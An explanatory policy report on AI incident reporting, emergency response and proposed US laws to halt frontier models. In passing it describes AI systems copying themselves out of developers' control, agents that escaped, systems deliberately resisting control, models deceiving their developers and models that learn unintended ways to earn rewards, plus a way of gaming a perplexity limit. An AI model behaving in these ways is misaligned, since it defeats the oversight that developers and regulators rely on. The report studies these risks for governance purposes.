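In October, the administration seemed to favor legal liability as a way to make companies careful. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to lead to fights over who would pay. The task force changed direction at a White House meeting on 12 November, where its officials advised federal agencies to relax their enforcement policies on cyber incidents so that AI companies would report serious ones. They argued that the existing standards for starting an enforcement case might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information. They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

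This account, reported by the Chinese financial news site JRJ, comes from a single official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was closed, so the details warrant some caution. The White House does not appear to have published the advice, and it is unclear which agencies have followed it or what a company must do to qualify.

The limit's effect on reporting depends on those conditions. If agencies are lenient with every company, whether or not it reports, companies gain nothing by reporting. If the limit applies only to prompt and honest reports, it resembles the aviation program. The 12 months are also a problem because agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. A company that reports in January 2027 would want a written promise that the agency will not use its report in 2028. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and in October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill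 to make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A good immunity rule would exclude companies that were reckless, hid evidence or restarted an agent without fixing the cause. It would also preserve victims' claims for compensation. An agency can write such conditions into its own enforcement policy now, but only Congress can stop reports from being used as evidence in court.

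Companies will also care about who reads their reports. Pilots send theirs to NASA, which cannot punish them, but the task force that will design the AI reporting system includes the head of the FTC, which can sue the companies that report. CAISSI, the testing center formerly called CAISI, would be a more natural recipient because it cannot fine anyone. However, the White House recently asked some CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which has raised concerns about CAISSI's independence. Michael was still working with the companies on the reporting protocol in mid-November. He could solve part of the problem by having CAISSI or CISA receive the reports and remove companies' names before sending them to the FTC, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description might still identify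 the company.

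## Designs for joint warning and emergency response

Once the government receives an incident report, somebody still has to contain the danger and warn the people it threatens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. The Forum expects the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead most responses. That makes sense when one company has one faulty model, but it leaves open who leads when several companies' models pose the same danger.

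### Plans for one company at a time

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have planned mainly for prevention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and their frameworks name who decides whether to hold back a model. But these triggers govern only actions inside one company, and they treat each hazard separately. Mengesha gives examples that they do not clearly cover, such as a cyberattack that compromises safety at a biology lab, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. In such a crisis, companies and agencies would have to discuss their plans for the first time or act without knowing what the others intended.

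This evidence comes from reading a few companies' policies and provides little information about governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which rated 24 countries, provides some. Around 40% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for responding to and recovering from AI incidents, but fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

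*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, proposed a framework for handling such incidents, and several other frameworks followed. None of these publications commits a company or agency to act.

Mengesha explains the lack of preparation partly with experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When players did not know the threshold for disaster, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Developers and governments are similarly unsure which AI capability would be too dangerous and how the others would react to it.

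### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of dangerous scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan, which states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
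3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
4. The parties test the plans in drills, and the panel updates the scenarios.

For example, a hospital network might plan to rely on a cloud provider that plans to shut down in the same emergency. The two would normally discover this only during the emergency, but the registry could reveal it beforehand.

A developer that files a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would have to be large. If restricting a model for a month costs the developer $50 million and the bond is $10 million, the developer saves $40 million by breaking its promise. But a larger bond gives the developer more reason to file a vague trigger or one that it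 will probably never reach, so the authority would need the power to reject weak plans.

Mengesha acknowledges that organizations may file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out, and that industry or officials may try to control which scenarios the panel considers. Mengesha still recommends starting, with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This is probably the easiest of the 2026 proposals to try, since it could begin in one country without a new law. However, if competitors read each other's filings, they would be sharing plans to restrict their products, which could raise the antitrust problem described earlier.

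### Borrowing from bank regulation

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks that many banks shared. Later reforms, including the international Basel III rules, added tools for addressing risks to the whole financial system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI oversight has the same gap that bank regulation had before the crisis. For instance, one technique for getting past safeguards might work on several developers' models before any developer has finished its own review.

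Under the proposal, "finders" such as company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would submit structured reports to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send each to one of four groups of "defenders", which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control over AI, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would refer extreme cases to the US National Security Council. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, and a warning would go out if two or more developers fell to the same kind of attack within one reporting period.

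The second layer adjusts safeguards to risk, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. It uses three measures, which Mehta illustrates with an invented research agent that about 400 employees of one developer use:

| Measure | How it is calculated | Example | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training operations × autonomy × reach, with autonomy and reach scored from 0 to 1 | 3.15 × 10²⁵, or 6.4 × 10²⁵ on cautious scores | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
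| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours of expert testing, discounted for testers with less independence or access | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer in this example has disclosed only part of what its agent can do, so the coordinator uses the cautious scores, which put the agent in the strictest tier. The agent also misses both testing thresholds. The developer must therefore limit the agent's network access, stop it from writing code for production systems until an independent audit, and add no users or tools.

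Mehta counts an hour of testing at 40% if the tester can only query the model, so a developer can leave the strictest controls sooner by giving outsiders better access. The agent is 412 weighted hours short. To make that up, a national institute would need 1,030 hours of testing with query access alone, but only 412 with full access to the model's internals.

A Capability Surge Index would track how fast risk is growing across the leading developers. When it rises, the coordinator would decide whether to tighten the rules for all of them and would have to explain its decision publicly. A dangerous test result at one developer could also trigger stricter controls immediately.

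Mehta's index scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and widely used systems so far. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would stay the same, and this part of the index would miss the kind of shared buildup it is meant to detect. The index also includes dangerous-capability tests and scores on agent tasks, which should detect some of what the main measure misses.

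Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in places, because nobody can audit a model's capabilities as they would a balance sheet, AI changes within weeks or months, and no central bank can step in to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The thresholds are placeholders for a pilot to test. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could receive the reports while CAISI evaluates them, but neither has a mandate to require them. The pilot would be voluntary and would initially cover only models that developers use internally.

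### The World Internet Conference's division of tasks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* comes from the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, whose annual summit China's internet regulator helps to organize. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work. The listed contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as European and African organizations, but no American frontier developer. The report divides the work as follows:

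- **Governments** define who is responsible in high-risk settings and organize the response across departments and regions.
- **Developers** keep records of tests and releases, give evaluators what they need and reduce the risks found.
- **Deployers** log incidents, keep the ability to intervene and report problems back to developers.
- **Evaluators and standards bodies** test independently, help to judge how severe an incident is, and state their uncertainties and conflicts of interest.
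- **International organizations** align terms, connect national contacts and support joint exercises. The UN continues its work on training and its Global Dialogue.
- **The public and civil society groups** report warning signs and take part in oversight, through channels that protect their privacy.

The World Internet Conference also calls for common reporting fields, specialist contacts in each country, criteria for escalation and deadlines for response. It does not set the criteria or deadlines itself, and it leaves out military uses. Its proposal is much less specific than Mehta's design, but Chinese companies helped write it, so it may be easier for China and the United States to use together than a system built around American agencies.

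### A hypothetical danger in four models

Suppose that an outside evaluator discovers that four released models can write working attacks on the equipment that controls water treatment plants. American developers A, B and C each run their own model and can restrict it. Developer D, based in China, has published its model's weights, which thousands of people have downloaded. No attack has happened yet. For the table, also suppose that each design is in operation and that Mehta's has expanded to cover released models.

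| | Mengesha's registry | Mehta's coordinator | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | The design gives the evaluator no reporting channel | The US coordinator, then the cyber defenders | National contacts, who alert each other |
| Who decides? | Each party, following its own plan | The coordinator ranks the threat, and the National Security Council takes extreme cases | Each government, within its own borders |
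| Who acts? | Developers, cloud providers and water utilities, if they filed plans | Defenders start the agreed steps, and A, B and C restrict access | Companies fix what they control, and governments coordinate |
| Who informs the public? | Nobody named | Nobody named, although defenders coordinate disclosure | Several parties share "risk communication", with no lead |
| What has no answer? | Who declares that a trigger has been met | How to make a developer comply, or reach D | What happens if governments disagree |

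The evaluator first needs to know whom to call. Mehta's design handles this best, because one office receives the report and is likely to notice that the four models share a danger. Without such an office, the evaluator might tell A, B and C separately, and each could assume that only its own model was affected. The Frontier Model Forum's members could pass the warning to each other, but D would not receive it that way. In the EU, the scientific panel could also send the AI Office a formal alert.

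A, B and C could act within hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that a company can revoke or restrict access to a model that is causing an emergency, and that Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a much smaller problem. The company could also call in outside experts it had vetted beforehand. But as in the release game, A could lose customers by acting first, and none of the designs includes the legal power to make all three act together.

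Restricting the other models would not protect the water plants from D's model. Somebody has to tell the utilities which equipment is vulnerable and how to isolate it, ideally before the public learns of the danger, since attackers would also learn what to try from an announcement. Mengesha's registry is the only design under which the utilities would have been asked for their own plans in advance.

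The designs could therefore work better together. Mehta's coordinator could receive the warning and declare that a trigger had been met, Mengesha's filings would show what each party had promised to do, and the World Internet Conference's contacts could pass the warning to Beijing. A statute would still need to name one official to inform the public.

### What the exercises found

In June 2024, CISA ran the first US government exercise on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise included more than 50 experts from government and from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose the scenario. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which added infrastructure operators and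 tested a draft playbook for working together. Both exercises had the right mix of participants, but they dealt with cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. CISA's summary lists their aims but includes no assessment of how well participants performed.

The most informative results come from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed the exercises. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over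 FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They did not know which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help.

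These findings support setting thresholds in advance and giving governments their own evaluators. But the participants were all officials, so the exercises tested how governments would decide, not whether developers, utilities and evaluators could work together. Three sessions also cannot show that agreed thresholds would have led to better decisions. Organizers could test this by running the same scenario with two similar groups and giving only one a plan with agreed thresholds.

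The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants from outside government had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. Companies also hold private exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, mainly by planning how to educate members of Congress. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. Political preparation is legitimate, but it does not help infrastructure operators, such as water utilities, respond to an emergency.

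### False alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so most warnings will probably be false. Suppose evaluators send 200 reports a year, of which four describe a real emergency, and a first check catches 90% of the real ones but also passes 5% of the others. Only 27% of the roughly 13 reports that get through are real. If a second, independent team checks those with the same accuracy, 87% of the reports that remain are real. But the second check takes time and increases missed emergencies from one every 30 months to about one every 16 months.

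These numbers are invented, but they suggest matching each step to the strength of the evidence. After one check, the coordinator could privately warn developers and utilities, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. It could wait for the second check before asking companies to withdraw a product. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, so it matters that few of them lead to such requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad reporting rules would bury important signals, though its members also have an interest in reporting less.

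Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a related distinction between accidents and AI systems that deliberately resist control. Accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, call for automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly, like the halts that stop trading when share prices plunge. Deliberate resistance calls for a planned series of stronger measures, which officials authorize one at a time. The most extreme is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. A shutdown caused by a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, so a single evaluator's finding should not be enough to trigger one.

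### Concentrated power and secrecy

A coordinator that sees every developer's dangerous findings would be a target for industry lobbying. Mehta proposes waiting periods before the coordinator's officials can work for a developer, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with members from several groups, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims.

The coordinator could also become a threat. A government might use safety reports to spy on companies, demand secret access to their models, or punish developers it dislikes. To guard against this, Mehta proposes legal limits on how the government may use the data. Reports would exclude model weights and user data, companies and civil society groups would have seats on an oversight board, and courts could review major decisions. The system would also expire unless legislators renewed it.

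These safeguards have drawbacks. An expiry date could let the emergency system lapse, as the 2015 cyber-sharing law has, which would be worse than keeping a system that needs reform. Mehta also wants developers' technical staff to serve in the defender groups but withdraw from cases that involve their employer. In the scenario with four models, that could remove most of the people who understand the problem. The group could keep them as witnesses who answer questions but take no part in decisions.

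Some secrecy is unavoidable because response plans reveal weak defenses to attackers. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available but restrict the plans to the parties and the authority. The officials in the European exercises found specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. Warning only listed organizations would help a large utility but could miss a small one that nobody had listed. A deadline for telling the public would limit the harm from such omissions and prevent a developer or government from hiding a danger indefinitely.

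### Weights that nobody can recall

The designs would help least against D's model. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* reports that thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed already circulate freely. Websites could remove D's files and cloud providers could refuse to run them, but neither would affect copies on private computers. The World Internet Conference suggests releasing open models in phases, depending on their capabilities and the risk of misuse, and keeping records of who redistributes them. Phased release could prevent the next case, but it would not help with D's model because that is already public.

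After an open-weight model with a dangerous capability is released, the main option is to protect the targets, such as utilities. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so a warning is most valuable when the capability first appears in a closed model. Utilities then have a little time to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up.

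## Federal bills and proposals to limit AI capabilities

The designs for emergency response leave out the legal power to make a developer stop. As of December 2026, three proposals in Congress would create that power: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

### From disclosure to the power to stop a model

Until spring 2026, federal policymakers mostly debated whether to override state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change in focus to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

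The administration soon began to influence, without a statute, how companies released their models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalized a practice of government approval.

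Congress began with disclosure, and a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws in one respect, since it did not require anyone to be hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the definition left out models that deceive their developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

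On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill would require disclosure and allow the emergency suspension of a model, but it would still override the state laws.

After AI agents escaped in the summer, senators sought further limits on AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring a "kill switch", Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI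 kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of these had a date for a vote.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate to demand, at minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

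### Three bills compared

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the current proposals and rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Released | Summary on 19 November | 3 December | Outline on 19 November, text on 2 December |
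| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard to meet | No binding federal safety standard | Whatever the government requires for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
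| Power to block | The government can block dangerous models | No release of an advanced model without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row shows the biggest change since July. Only the SAFE AI draft clearly meets all three September demands, because the FRONTIER Act sets no binding standard.

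The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help a company in Hugging Face's position, which would otherwise have to prove that the developer was careless. The outline adds civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

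If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and existing developers a year to publish their safety frameworks.

All three proposals also have little time left to pass. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

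### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act spells out a blocking power in detail. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
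2. A provisional order suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per day, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single violation. Willful violations would be crimes. In the release game, these penalties are large enough to matter even to a leading developer, and the government would likely detect a violation because it already knows about the model.

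The procedure would also have been the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so officials would have found it harder to back informal requests, like the one about GPT-5.6, with a threat.

The bill's standard for ordinary oversight is more questionable. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass. Its developer would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

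The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the regulator raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. This is another weakness, because developers may be able to build dangerous models with less computing power as training methods improve, and the regulator would need Congress to bring those models under the law.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act establishes the under secretary, who would have to write the rules and license the verifiers, in only a single line among the definitions.

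### Government evaluators or private verifiers

Government evaluators placed inside a company can tell the regulator about a dangerous test result the day they see it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would have had 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, although it could demand unredacted records at any time. Government evaluators also do not depend on the developer for fees.

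There are few enough leading developers for government testing to be feasible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a plan for private assessors, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. But if each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, five teams of ten would cost $15 million a year, which is more than CAISI's entire budget of $10 million.

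Understaffing would affect the two kinds of blocking power differently. If a model needs approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, an overworked regulator would either delay safe models or approve models without looking closely. An overworked regulator would miss dangerous models if developers can release them unless the government objects. Supporters of a licensing system therefore need to secure funding as well as legal authority.

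AI evaluators who spend years at one company may start to adopt its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators could also rotate between companies, though they would lose some of their knowledge of a company's systems each time.

Political pressure is harder to fix. The administration that told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports could also tell evaluators to overlook a favored company's model or search for faults in a rival's. Private verifiers would provide a second opinion, at least if they could publish it.

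Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit behind several state bills on verifiers. He argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but competing verifiers can. In comments published by Capitol Releases, he said verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July FRONTIER Act tried to ensure this by taking away a verifier's license if a model it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier would keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to record the problems they find, but only if someone else is likely to discover what they missed.

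The two approaches could be combined, with government evaluators testing for the most severe dangers and private verifiers checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. Like the July FRONTIER Act, the bill uses outside evaluators and gives the government a way to stop a model, but both provisions are much weaker.

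| | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Verifiers licensed by the government | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the government must show | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
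| Federal standards | Minimum rules for company frameworks and verifiers | The department could never set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| State laws | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

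The department would then have to make its own detailed case in court, where the judge would defer to neither the department nor the evaluator. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the objections. Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

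Hashim himself objects that the draft could not adapt. It would override state laws and leave the department unable to set standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with addressing containment failures and automated AI research.

Requiring a court order prevents an official from shutting down a company's product alone, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a company might fear that power. But a court case takes time, and under the draft the model would presumably stay available until the judge ruled. The July FRONTIER Act lets the government suspend a model first and gives the developer a quick hearing afterward. That seems the better way to divide the risk, because a company can recover from a mistaken 45-day suspension more easily than the public can from a mass-casualty attack.

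Anthropic initially defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other problems.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Besides letting CAISI block individual dangerous models, the SAFE AI draft would let it require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people directing the work.

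As worded, the provision has companies specify the bounds, so its strength would depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound so loose that the company would never reach it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a call for standards to keep people ["in control of the future"](S7).

OpenAI suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

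### What a perplexity limit would measure

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a real text, multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, and adjusts for the text's length. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. The table uses invented probabilities for a four-word text:

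| Model | Probabilities of the actual words | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/64 | 2.83 |
| B | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/16 | 2.00 |
| B, with blurred predictions | 3/8, 3/8, 3/8, 3/8 | 81/4,096 | 2.67 |

Suppose developers agree not to go below 2.5 without better safeguards. A is within the limit and B is not. A real test would need a very long text that none of the models had seen in training. It would also need to adjust for how each model splits text into pieces, for instance by scoring each character.

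Perplexity is attractive because it is easy to measure, gives one number for every developer, and doesn't require prior agreement on which abilities are dangerous. But Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

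A developer could train A with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, until it could carry out a cyberattack by itself. This might barely change A's perplexity on ordinary text, leaving it within the limit. Better tools or more time to work on a problem could also make A more dangerous without affecting its perplexity.

The last row shows one way to cheat. B's developer mixes a little random guessing into every prediction, which lowers the probability of each correct word from 1/2 to about 3/8. The model now passes, but it still ranks the words in the same order, so it is just as useful to someone who always takes its first choice. An evaluator with full access could find the added guessing, but one who saw only the scores might miss it.

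Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. This could make matters worse, because models trained that way sometimes learn to earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend. Instead of being the only limit, perplexity would be safer as one of several triggers, alongside tests of hacking, biology and autonomous research.

### Who would set, check and enforce a limit

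Under the SAFE AI draft, CAISI could require a limit, and government evaluators could check compliance from inside the company. Civil penalties and the power to block a release would enforce the limit. An agreement among developers would need substitutes for all of these. At minimum, an outside body would have to choose the test text, keep it secret and run the test, because a developer near the limit has a strong incentive to report a score within it. The developers would also need to solve the antitrust problem described earlier.

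The most obvious gap in a federal limit is foreign developers. The Frontier Model Forum's director put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, so a six-month hold could erase it. The loss might be smaller because some foreign developers catch up by copying American models, and slower American progress would give them less to copy. But a developer that relied on its own research could keep advancing. A limit lasting years would probably need China's agreement and a way to verify compliance.

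The form of a limit determines whether it protects incumbents. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some capability index and a rival scores 50. If both may grow by at most 20% a year, they reach 144 and 72 after two years, and the rival can never catch up. If nobody may go above 120 without better safeguards, the leader has to stop there while the rival closes the gap. A ceiling is therefore better for competition than an equal cap on growth, although testing costs would still burden small companies more. Congress could also exempt developers well behind the leaders from a growth cap.

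A limit would also delay useful models, including ones that could help with medical research or fix software flaws. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly developers can show that their safeguards work, and nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough for a model much more capable than its testers. Regulators could reduce the harm from the delay by letting vetted hospitals or security teams use a model before its general release.

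If most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect 18 months after enactment, the first growth limits would apply to models several generations beyond today's. Until then, the government would have only the emergency halt, which it could use against a model that was already dangerous but could not use to slow the work leading up to one.
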